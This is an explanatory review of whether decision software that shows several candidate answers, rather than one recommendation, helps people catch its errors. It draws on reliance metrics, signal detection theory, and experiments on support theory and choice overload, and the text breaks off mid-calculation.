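# Does showing users several candidate answers help them catch errors in decision software?

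## What is being compared, and how error detection is measured

Decision software proposes an answer, such as a diagnosis, a route, or the name of someone on camera, and a person makes the final decision. Suppose a doctor enters the findings for a patient with a fever, chest pain and trouble breathing, and the program displays only "pneumonia". Another version of the program displays "pneumonia, heart failure, pulmonary embolism", in that order. (A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the lung, and it can kill within hours.) Both versions put pneumonia first, so both have the wrong top answer if the patient has a clot. The question is whether the doctor is more likely to notice the error when the program shows all three diagnoses.

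Showing a doctor several diagnoses could help them catch an error because the right one may be on the list. But the doctor also sees the longer list when pneumonia is correct, and then it takes time to read and may lead them away from a good diagnosis. Some designers would show the alternatives, some would show only the best answer, and others would show the evidence and have the doctor answer first. The dispute stems from a worry about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little checking.

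### The displays

The screen that reads "pneumonia" is a single recommendation. The screen with three diseases is a candidate list, usually ranked and usually of fixed length, however hard the case. A prediction set is a candidate list whose length varies with the model's uncertainty. The designer picks a rate, say 95%, and the software makes its lists long enough to include the right answer in that share of cases. The list might be "pneumonia" alone for an easy case and six diseases for a hard one. For any type of list, coverage is the share of cases in which the right answer appears. When the list omits the embolism, the doctor has to think of it unaided, as with a single recommendation.

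A second opinion comes from another person or another model. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw a model's answer, and some also saw the answer of another worker who had read the same review without the model's help. Unlike a runner-up on a list, which always differs from the top answer, a second opinion may agree with the first, so the user can also learn something from agreement.

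A single language model can also supply several candidate answers, because it generates text partly by chance and may answer the same question differently each time. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, ran each of their questions through OpenAI's GPT-5-mini twenty times and took the most frequent answer as the model's own. They used the repeats for their calculations, but an interface could show them to users, who would then see whether the answers were split eleven to nine or all the same. However, since all twenty answers come from one model, a mistake built into the model can appear in every one.

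In a cockpit or control room, the candidate answers may come from hardware. When two airspeed indicators differ by 60 knots, the pilot has two candidate answers, with no ranking and usually no explanation. The pilot knows that at least one is wrong and has to work out which.

The effect of a display depends on what it replaces. Xu and colleagues also tested a list that showed participants GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, before they gave their own. On the questions where the model was least confident, the list raised participants' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. But the comparison group had no help, so we can't tell whether the second answer added anything to the first. To settle the doctor's case, an experiment has to compare showing several answers with showing one, and keep the rest of the screen the same.

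### Where they sit on the automation scale

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up a ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate undersea vehicles remotely. The best-known wording of the scale comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers every option at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. From level 5 upward it also acts. At level 5 it acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time. The computer's control continues to increase up to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the person.

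The argument over the doctor's screen therefore falls between levels 2 and 4. A ranked list is hard to place because a hurried doctor can read only the top line and treat it as a level 4 suggestion. A prediction set can be at level 3 for one patient and level 4 for another. The scale describes one person using one computer, so it has no level for a second opinion.

Instrument readings fit better into the 2000 paper's four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. Two airspeed readings belong to the first stage, while a list of diagnoses belongs to a later one, after someone has gathered the findings. In either form, the scale measures how much of the work the computer does, not how well the decisions turn out.

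### Reliance, accuracy and workload

Lu and colleagues define the two basic measures. Over-reliance is the share of the software's wrong answers that a person follows. Under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person does not follow. Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, depends on both.

The simplest statistic, how often people agree with the software, is a poor measure of how well they catch its errors. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the software is right 66.7% of the time and people follow 66.7% of its answers. Their decisions could be anywhere from 33.3% correct, if they reject only right answers, to 100% correct, if they reject only wrong answers and correct them all.

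Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance. A display that makes people reject more answers, whether correct or incorrect, will lower over-reliance, so it will look successful to a reader who sees only that figure.

About half of those experiments use a newer pair of measures, which require people to answer once before they see the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switch to the software's right answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. The pair distinguishes using advice from merely agreeing with it, but it works poorly for candidate lists. Suppose the doctor first thinks of heart failure, the program's top answer is pneumonia, and the third line of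 the list leads the doctor to the embolism. The doctor's first answer and the program's top answer were both wrong, and Raees and Papangelis's table shows no category for this case under these measures, even though candidate lists are meant to help people make such corrections. Lu and colleagues left these measures out because much everyday software shows its recommendation straight away, so there is no first answer to record.

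Workload is the time and mental effort a decision takes. Researchers time the decision, have people rate their effort on a questionnaire, or give them a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a light comes on. They treat slow or missed responses to the second task as a sign that the main task left little attention to spare. Only 5 of the 22 experiments included a question about mental demand. Time is easier to record but harder to interpret, because someone who spends ten extra seconds on a list may be checking it or may be confused.

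### Judging better or doubting more

A doctor who rejects everything a program proposes will catch all its mistakes but also reject all its correct answers. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out signals from noise, distinguishes this blanket doubt from the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who watch for errors in software. They treat the error as the signal, so rejecting a wrong answer is a hit and rejecting a right answer is a false alarm.

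The theory works like this. Each answer arouses some degree of suspicion in the user. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but there is overlap, since some correct diagnoses look odd and some mistaken ones look perfect. The user rejects an answer when suspicion passes a threshold. In the basic model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. Bias is the position of the threshold, often written c. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

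d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A high c means that the user rarely rejects an answer. If a display only makes users warier, c falls, and hits and falsealarms both rise. d′ rises when the display helps users tell wrong answers from right ones, so they can catch more errors without rejecting more right answers.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, fitted such a model to ten datasets from experiments published between 2019 and 2024, all with AI systems older than today's. They count following right advice as the hit, the reverse of the labelling used here, which leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those averages correspond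 to a d′ of roughly 0.4, which indicates a weak ability to tell right advice from wrong. People mostly kept their own answers, so they rejected most of the wrong advice but also most of the right advice.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly divides the accuracy people lose into two parts. One loss comes from following the software too often or too rarely overall, and the other from failing to distinguish one case from another. Telling people to increase or decrease their trust in the software can reduce only the first loss.

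### Detecting an error and correcting it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) splits human oversight into monitoring, which is a signal detection task, and intervention. A doctor who doubts the program's diagnosis of pneumonia and settles on heart failure, when the patient has a clot, has detected the error without correcting it. The final diagnosis is as wrong as the program's, although the doubt may at least lead to a scan.

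When there are only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. Anyone who rejects "positive" for one of Lu and colleagues' film reviews has chosen "negative". When there are many possible answers, a list may mainly affect whether users find the right one, because a single recommendation gives a doctor who doubts it no alternatives to consider. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) use a strict measure that counts an "error recovery" only when a person both rejects the wrong answer and picks the right one.

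### What a hundred cases add up to

Suppose that the software is right in 80 of 100 cases, and that users behave as follows with each display. The numbers are invented.

| | One answer | With alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, of 80 | 76 | 70 |
| Wrong answers corrected, of 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 82 | 82 |

Error correction has doubled and accuracy is exactly where it was, because users also rejected six more right answers.

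In this example the alternatives gave users useful information, but users also doubted more, which cancelled the benefit. If they replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the right one, the formulas give a d′ of 1.12 with one answer and 1.40 with several, so they judged somewhat better with the alternatives. They also lowered their threshold for rejecting an answer. If they had only lowered the threshold, with d′ still at 1.12, they would have corrected about 10 wrong answers, rejected 10 right ones, as they actually did, and finished with 80 right decisions. If they had reached the higher d′ and still rejected only 4 right answers, they would have corrected about 8 wrong ones and finished with 84 right decisions.

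The general rule is short. Let p be the software's accuracy, g the rise in the share of wrong answers that users correct, and l the rise in the share of right answers that they reject. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)g − pl

In the table, g is 30 percentage points and l is 7.5, which gives 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 7.5 = 0. Showing alternatives leaves overall accuracy unchanged when g is p/(1 − p) times l. At p = 0.80 that ratio is 4, so users must correct 4 percentage points more of the wrong answers for each additional point of right answers they reject. At p = 0.95 the ratio is 19. If users of the 95% system already correct 30% of its errors, g cannot exceed 70 points, so a display that makes them reject even 4 points more of the right answers lowers overall accuracy, even if they correct every error.

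In a real case, Cohen and colleagues had people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that the model was right on 60% of them. One group of 20 saw only the model's answer, and another 20 also saw the probability it gave to every option. The group that saw probabilities had higher error recovery (35.0% against 27.5%) but followed fewer of the right answers (55.0% against 62.5%). The gain g and the loss l were both 7.5 points. At p = 0.60 the break-even ratio is 1.5, so g must be more than 1.5 times l for accuracy to rise. Accuracy was instead lower with the probabilities, at 47.0% against 48.5%. A gap that small between groups of 20 could easily be chance, so the case is more useful as an example of the arithmetic than as evidence against showing probabilities.

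A third group in the same experiment read an explanation that the model wrote. They followed 89.2% of the right answers, recovered from 47.5% of the wrong ones, and reached 72.5% accuracy. Here l was negative, so there was no trade-off. In the visual puzzles that Cohen and colleagues also tested, explanations had no such effect, and people who read them recovered from only 16.2% of the model's errors.

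All these calculations weight wrong decisions equally, but some do much more harm than others. A missed clot may kill the patient, while a scan for a clot that isn't there exposes the patient to some radiation and wastes money and time. If leaving an error uncorrected does k times the harm of rejecting a right answer, the break-even ratio falls to p/(1 − p) divided by k. With k = 10, it is 0.4 at p = 0.80 and 1.9 at p = 0.95, so a display that lowers accuracy may still be safer.

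The same ratio sets the best threshold for a single decision. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* explains that in signal detection theory the threshold is a likelihood ratio, and its best value depends on the payoffs. Suppose the software is 80% accurate. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the doctor should reject the top answer only when the findings are at least four times as likely if that answer is wrong as if it is right. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.4 times. Both figures assume that a doctor who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one. If that happens only half the time, both thresholds double. A list could therefore help even a doctor who gets no better at detecting errors, by making it more likely that the doctor finds the correct diagnosis after rejecting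 a wrong one.

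## The case for showing alternatives

The argument for showing a doctor three possible diagnoses instead of one is that people rarely think of answers they aren't shown. A doctor who sees only "pneumonia" may never consider a blood clot. If the software lists both, the doctor can weigh one against the other. The right diagnosis is also among the software's top three more often than it is ranked first, so the list gives the doctor a better chance of catching the software's errors.

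Much of the evidence on how people treat alternatives that are shown or left out comes from psychology experiments done between the 1970s and the 1990s, in which people made judgements without software.

### Causes missing from a list

Engineers use fault trees to sort everything that could go wrong in a complex system into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that fails to start. Its seven main branches were a weak battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

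Other mechanics did the same with a tree from which the researchers had removed three branches. They should have assigned all the cases from those branches to "all other problems", since the missing causes still stop cars from starting. But that category grew by only about half as much as it should have, and the mechanics assigned the remaining cases to the branches they could still see. Non-mechanics missed far more. The mechanics presumably knew about the missing causes from their work, but this only partly made up for the gaps in the tree.

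Doctors show the same tendency. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 22-year-old woman to 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford. She had had pain low on the right side of her abdomen for 12 hours. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb) and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All knew that the patient had only one condition and that their probabilities should add up to 100%.

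The doctors gave "none of the above" an average of 50% with the short list, but gave the same set of possibilities a total of 69% when the long list named some of them. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. If the averages add up to 100%, ectopic pregnancy fell only from about 19% to 15%, so gastroenteritis accounted for most of the drop. Appendicitis is a textbook cause of pain in that spot, yet the doctors gave it and the other unnamed conditions too little weight until they saw the names.

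These results support a weaker claim than the one that opens the argument. People do consider answers they cannot see, but they underestimate how likely those answers are. The doctors with the short list still assigned half of the total probability to conditions that it did not name.

### Why naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people judge the probability of a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death due to an accident" covers the same deaths as "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but the longer description usually seems likelier. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is

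P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s is support, the strength of the evidence that a person has in mind for each. Breaking a vague hypothesis into named parts generally raises its total support.

Suppose the doctor's support for pneumonia is 6 and for "something else" is 4, which makes pneumonia 60% likely. The program then names heart failure and embolism. The doctor's support is now 3 for heart failure, 2 for embolism and 2 for anything else, or 7 in all. The probability of pneumonia drops to 6/13, or 46%, although the doctor has learned nothing new about the patient. (The numbers are invented.)

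Naming a possibility can remind people of something they had overlooked, or it can draw their attention to something they already knew. Redelmeier and colleagues found that drawing attention to a possibility can be enough to make people judge it more likely. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians, each of whom judged the probability of one outcome. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. The four outcomes cover every possibility, so the averages should add up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. The physicians already knew that a patient could live or die, yet each group overrated the outcome it was asked about, and all four averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

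The effect disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Among 149 medical students who read about the same patient, half judged the chance that he would survive his hospital stay and half the chance that he would die during it. Their average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Naming one of two outcomes already brings the other to mind. On this theory, showing a runner-up should help little when someone is deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, and much more when a doctor is choosing among dozens of diseases.

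Naming specific alternatives can also change what people do. In another of Redelmeier and colleagues' experiments, 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache who had taken steroids for years to treat lupus, an autoimmune disease. One version said that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other listed sinusitis and four more serious conditions, among them an infection and a bleed inside the skull. Among students who read the short version, 20% chose a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one.

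### Something to test the top answer against

A doctor who looks only for signs of pneumonia may find them in a patient with a blood clot in the lung, because both conditions can cause chest pain and trouble breathing. A swollen leg would be more informative because it suggests a clot rather than pneumonia, but the doctor has little reason to check the legs unless they are already considering a clot. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) describe strong inference, a method in which a scientist first lists plausible hypotheses and then gathers data that can distinguish between them.

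Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested whether thinking about the other side corrects biased judgement. Their two experiments, with 150 people, examined how people weigh new evidence on social issues and how they check their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers told some people to consider the opposite and showed others materials that made the opposite possibility more prominent. Considering the opposite corrected more of the bias than instructions to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The materials resemble a candidate list more closely than the instructions do, because they show people the alternative without telling them how to think.

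Experts can benefit too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of a suggested number to pull a person's own estimate toward it. They found that experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it.

The alternative has to be plausible, but it need not be the opposite of the first answer. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, started from the finding that people who explain why something might happen come to think it more likely. They gave 115 baseball fans information about the seven teams in one division. Most then wrote down why the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some went on to explain why another team might. Everyone then estimated the Expos' chances.

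| What people explained | Estimated chance of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

The Cardinals and the Cubs were reasonable contenders. The Marlins were a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last, and explaining how they might win did not significantly lower the estimate for the Expos.

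In another of Hirt and Markman's studies, 548 students read about a football game between two fictional schools. Explaining a narrow win and then a large win by the same team removed the bias just as effectively as explaining a win by each team. A second candidate might therefore help users catch errors even when it is also wrong. For example, seeing "heart failure" could make the doctor less committed to pneumonia when the patient has neither. In a third study, of 307 students, those who gave two explanations were as confident in their judgements as those who gave one, which suggests that the second explanation does more than confuse people.

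This may not apply to software, for two reasons. The second explanation only brought people back to where they would have been if they had explained nothing, so it removed a bias the experimenters had created. A recommendation may create a similar bias, especially if the user tries to work out why it could be right, but these studies did not test that. Writing out how another team might win also takes far more thought than reading the second line of a list.

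Trying to think of alternatives can strengthen a person's original belief, and a list of candidate answers spares users that work. In experiments on people who keep a belief after learning that its basis was false, those who had to list many reasons for a different outcome held the belief more firmly than those who had to list only a few. They probably found the reasons hard to think of and took the difficulty as a sign that the other outcome was unlikely.

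### How many errors come within reach

Three candidates include the top answer, so their coverage cannot be lower than the top answer's accuracy. The useful figure is the share of the software's errors for which the right answer appears further down. If p is the software's accuracy and C is the coverage of the list, that share is

r = (C − p) / (1 − p)

Suppose the software's top answer is right in 80 of 100 cases and its three-item list includes the right answer in 92. Of the 20 cases with a wrong top answer, 12 have the right answer in second or third place, so r is 0.6. The other 8 lists omit it, so even with 92% coverage, the doctor cannot correct two in five of the errors by choosing from the list.

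### When the right answer is not on the list

In those 8 cases, the findings on missing causes are evidence against showing the list. The mechanics used the line for "all other problems" too little even when they could see it, and a list of three diagnoses may not have such a line. A doctor who has weighed pneumonia against heart failure and embolism may feel that the search is over when the patient actually has a disease that isn't on the list. According to support theory, each listed diagnosis gains support, which leaves a smaller share of belief for all the unlisted ones.

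Users could therefore be less likely to think of the right answer when a list omits it than when they see no list. This is an inference, because Fischhoff and colleagues compared fuller trees with sparser ones, and Redelmeier and colleagues compared longer lists with shorter ones. Neither group compared an incomplete list with a single wrong answer, which also omits the right one.

The baseball study offers some evidence against this. People who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs did not rank that team significantly higher afterwards. They did rank the Philadelphia Phillies higher, moving them from an average predicted finish of about third to about second, although the experimenters had not asked them to explain a Phillies win. Considering one plausible winner had led them to consider another. But the Phillies were easy to think of, since they were leading the division and the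 participants had just read about them. A doctor would find it much harder to think of a rare disease they last came across in medical school.

Showing poor candidates can do harm. *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment* (Windschitl and Chambers, 2004) reports six experiments in which adding implausible alternatives often made the leading one seem more likely, contrary to support theory. In one, people imagined holding 39 lottery tickets against a rival's 31. They felt better about their chances when two more players held 2 and 3 tickets, although this cut their real chance from 56% to 52%. When the extra players held 4 and 8 tickets, the effect disappeared. It appeared in bets and verbal ratings of likelihood but not in numerical estimates, and it was stronger under time pressure. A hurried doctor might therefore trust a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia more because the two diseases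 listed below it look implausible.

The benefit and the harm can be put into one formula. Let a be the rise in the share of errors that users correct when the list contains the right answer, and b the fall when it does not. The overall gain in error correction is

g = ra − (1 − r)b

If r is 0.6, a is 30 points and b is 20 points, the gain is 10 points, compared with 18 if omissions did no harm. By the break-even rule, a 10-point gain at 80% accuracy is worthwhile only if the share of right answers that users reject rises by less than 2.5 points. The values of a and b here are invented, and real ones cannot be estimated from the experiments on probability judgement.

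### From doubt to a right decision

The list improves decisions only if users choose the right alternative when the top answer is wrong and keep the top answer when it is right. These experiments mostly measured belief, and often there was no right answer. The football teams were fictional, and Redelmeier and colleagues did not say what was wrong with the young woman. The Phillies did win their division, so the people who moved them up became more accurate, but that is a single outcome, and the team was already ahead.

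To improve users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′), and not just make them warier, the list has to lower their belief in wrong answers more than in right ones. The baseball study gives a reason to hope for this. When the software correctly suggests pneumonia, the alternatives may fit the findings badly and, like the Marlins in that study, barely lower the doctor's belief. If the patient has a clot instead, "pulmonary embolism" should fit well and make the doctor doubt the pneumonia diagnosis.

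This depends on how well the doctor can judge plausibility. Software usually offers the next most likely answers as alternatives, so in a hard case they may look convincing even when the top answer is right. Even the expert physicians who judged the heart attack patient overrated whichever outcome they were considering.

The longer list in the Stanford experiment halved the probability doctors gave to gastroenteritis. This moved them closer to the right diagnosis if the woman had appendicitis, but further from it if she had gastroenteritis.

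## The case for a single recommendation

A doctor takes longer to read three diagnoses than one, and gains nothing from the extra reading if the first is correct. The argument for a single recommendation has three premises. Comparing options takes time and attention, busy people do it badly, and when the top answer is usually right, extra candidates mostly give users a chance to switch to a wrong one. If the top answer is right 95% of the time, all the alternatives are wrong in at least 95 cases out of 100.

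### What it costs to read more

People take longer to decide when they are shown more material. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and chose again. When the screen highlighted the features that most influenced the suggestion, the second decision took 1.9 times as long as it did with no explanation. It took 3.2 times as long with a bar chart of the same information and 4 times as long with a written version. These were explanations of one answer, but users also have to read a second candidate or a second opinion.

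*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) comes closer to the question, comparing people who saw one AI analysis with people who saw several. Those who saw several took longer and reported slightly more "germane" load, psychologists' term for effort that goes into understanding a problem. They also gave much less weight to extreme results, and their final beliefs were closer to the median of the possible analyses. So the extra time did some good, if the median result is a better guide to the truth than an extreme one.

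People may not experience the extra reading as a burden. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers. The participants read short profiles and predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend, or would want to see a speed-dating partner again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Participants saw the advisers one after another and had to pick out the features each had used, so more advisers meant much more work. Yet people in the income task rated their confusion, on a scale from 0 to 6, at 2.40 with one adviser, 2.41 with three and 2.43 with five. The number of advisers also didn't significantly change how much they felt the AI had eased the burden of deciding.

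Those ratings could miss a real difference, because each person saw only one panel size and rated it after 50 cases. The accuracy figures are more informative. Three advisers raised average accuracy from 70.6% to 73.7% on income and median accuracy from 64% to 68% on dating, but made no significant difference on reoffending. Five advisers did not significantly beat one on any of the tasks, so any benefit from extra answers had run out by then, even though users had more to read.

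A single answer may also provide most of the benefit of AI support. In the visual puzzles that Cohen and colleagues used, people working alone got 24.6% right. With AI support they got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding an explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option to the prediction made no significant difference.

### When person and computer both produce options

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) is the best-known experimental support for leaving choices to the computer. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task that kept changing. The researchers divided the work into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and carrying it out. The levels of automation differed in whether the person, the computer or both performed each function. The automation also failed several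 times, which tested how well people could take over.

Performance was significantly worse when a person and a computer generated options together than when either did so alone. A likely reason is that operators have the extra work of reading the computer's options and reconciling them with their own while the situation keeps changing. When the computer selected the option, operators had a lower workload and better situation awareness, but performance improved only slightly. The lower workload and better awareness fit the argument for a single recommendation, since people who don't have to choose have more attention left for monitoring.

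The result on shared option generation is weaker evidence against candidate lists than it may appear, because a user who only selects from the software's options isn't sharing the work of generating them. But a doctor usually has some diagnosis in mind already, so reading the program's list comes close to sharing that work. A single recommendation would leave the doctor with less to reconcile with that diagnosis.

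### An extra drug on the list

A study of doctors' treatment choices tests the effect of an added option more directly. For *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) mailed medical scenarios to several groups, including 287 family doctors in Ontario. In one scenario, a patient with osteoarthritis was due to see a surgeon, and the doctor could also start a new drug. When there was one drug, 72% of the doctors prescribed it, but when there were two, only 53% prescribed either. Some doctors apparently started neither because it was hard to choose between them. Neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about artery surgery showed a similar pattern, as did legislators deciding about hospital closures.

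The finding became a standard argument for short lists. The paper had 622 citations by November 2025, according to *More options, more action* (Collins, 2025). The original researchers had been more cautious. A Stanford University News Service press release quotes them as calling the psychological factors "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions".

Later studies did not reproduce the effect. Roswarski, in *Human decision-making in medicine*, gave the osteoarthritis case to 190 physicians and found that the second drug made no difference. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, a randomised trial published in 2025 by Altinger, Maher and colleagues, found the opposite effect when it presented two cases to 402 American doctors. In an updated version of the osteoarthritis case, 57.5% of doctors added a drug when there was one option,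 and 67.8% did when there were two. The other case resembled decision software more closely. A patient with back pain wanted more of an opioid, and an alert asked the doctor to consider an anti-inflammatory drug instead. When the alert suggested one drug, 30.5% of doctors switched. When it suggested two, three or four, 55.2%, 58.8% and 55.2% did.

Altinger and colleagues suggest that doctors may have grouped the drugs together and read several anti-inflammatories as an implicit recommendation to use one. If a list of diagnoses works the same way, doctors who see three entries below "pneumonia" might think the program's confidence in its first answer is low, even when it is close to 100%.

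If extra options make doctors fall back on the existing plan, as the older result suggests, a candidate list could increase over-reliance, because the program's top answer is the obvious default. If they instead draw doctors away from the plan, as in the newer trial, the danger is under-reliance. The newer trial is larger and was registered, so it deserves more weight, at least for American primary care. It supports the premise that showing an alternative gives users a chance to move away from the top answer.

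Neither result shows whether doctors leave at the right times. Altinger and colleagues told their participants that there was no single right answer, and designed both cases so that staying and switching were reasonable. Overall, doctors who saw several drugs switched 18 percentage points more often. Suppose that a list of diagnoses made doctors leave the top answer 18 points more often whether it was right or wrong, and that they always found the right answer after leaving a wrong one. With software that is 80% accurate, the change in accuracy would be

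0.2 × 18 − 0.8 × 18 = −10.8 points

Defenders of the single recommendation fear this outcome, which follows only if the alternatives don't help doctors tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one.

People also abandon good advice for reasons unrelated to seeing a list of answers, and hiding the alternatives would not prevent this. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) studied people who knew that an AI's recommendations were 85% accurate. Those in the treatment group followed the recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, and the answers they substituted were right only about a quarter of the time.

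In some settings, the top answer may not be right often enough for this argument to hold. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians could see an AI's list of diagnoses. They chose its top diagnosis in 60.9% of visits and some diagnosis on the list in 84.2%. When they rejected the top diagnosis, they chose another from the list about 60% of the time. Because the clinicians had seen the list, these figures measure agreement with the AI, not accuracy. But if the top diagnosis was wrong in even half of the visits where they rejected it, it was right in well under 95% of all visits.

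### Alternatives that are hard to think of

Another argument for showing less is that some attempts to correct biased judgement have made it worse. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) examined hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been likely all along. In one experiment, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some learned which side had won and then estimated how likely that result would have seemed beforehand.

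| What students knew and did | Estimated chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48% |
| Knew who won | 58% |
| Knew, and listed 2 ways the other side could have won | 54% |
| Knew, and tried to list 10 ways | 68% |

Students who had to list ten ways the event could have ended differently rated the task much harder, and they ended up more convinced of the actual outcome than students who had listed none. The difficulty seems to have swayed them. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, which used a football game and the 2000 US presidential election, the effect disappeared when people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

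This counts against software that makes users come up with a long list of objections, but it applies much less to software that supplies the alternatives. The students were also listing reasons for one alternative outcome, not considering many outcomes. Still, a doctor shown ten candidate answers might try to argue for each, struggle with most of them, and grow surer of the first, which would be a reason to keep the list short.

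### What choice overload supports

The broader claim that too many options keep people from choosing comes mainly from research on shopping. In the most famous experiment, a grocery store put out either 6 or 24 jams for tasting. Of the shoppers who saw 6 jams, 30% bought a jam, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. A later attempt to reproduce the result in a German supermarket found no such effect.

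*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 people. The average effect of a larger assortment was virtually zero, but individual results varied widely. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and found an overall overload effect after accounting for differences in circumstances. Overload was more likely when the decision was difficult, the options were complex, people were unsure what they wanted, or they were trying to save effort. *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload* (McShane and Böckenholt, 2017) found that the size of the effect also depended heavily on what researchers measured. *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025), however, found that a wider choice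 of charities increased donations and improved donors' experience.

Two of the conditions that Chernev and colleagues identified, a difficult decision and a wish to save effort, apply to a tired doctor with a hard case, which gives some support to the premise that busy people compare options badly. But the experiments do not show that three diagnoses are too many. In the studies that Scheibehenne and colleagues combined, the small assortments averaged 7 options and the large ones 34, so a three-item list is shorter than the typical small one. The researchers also mostly recorded whether people chose anything and how satisfied they were. These outcomes do not measure errors, because a shopper who buys nothing has not made a mistake and a doctor can be satisfied with a wrong diagnosis.

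### Time saved and errors let through

A single recommendation saves effort partly because people don't check it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people spent only 54% as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it differed. Spending less time is sensible if the agreement is good evidence, but the second decision is also the last chance to catch a mistake that the person and the AI share. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar link between speed and acceptance when people judged AI answers, 70% of which were correct. Those who had a language model's help in checking the answers were faster than those with only a PDF, trusted the answers more and accepted more of them.

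Taking longer does not guarantee better judgement either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were more likely to keep a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong, but also more likely to reject the advice when it was right. Hard cases take longer, so the extra time may not have caused either result. Still, the pattern looks more like general doubt than better skill at telling right advice from wrong.

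Time and errors can go into one calculation. Let t be the extra time that a list adds to each case. As before, p is the software's accuracy and g the rise in the share of its errors that users correct. The time spent for each additional error corrected is then

t / [(1 − p)g]

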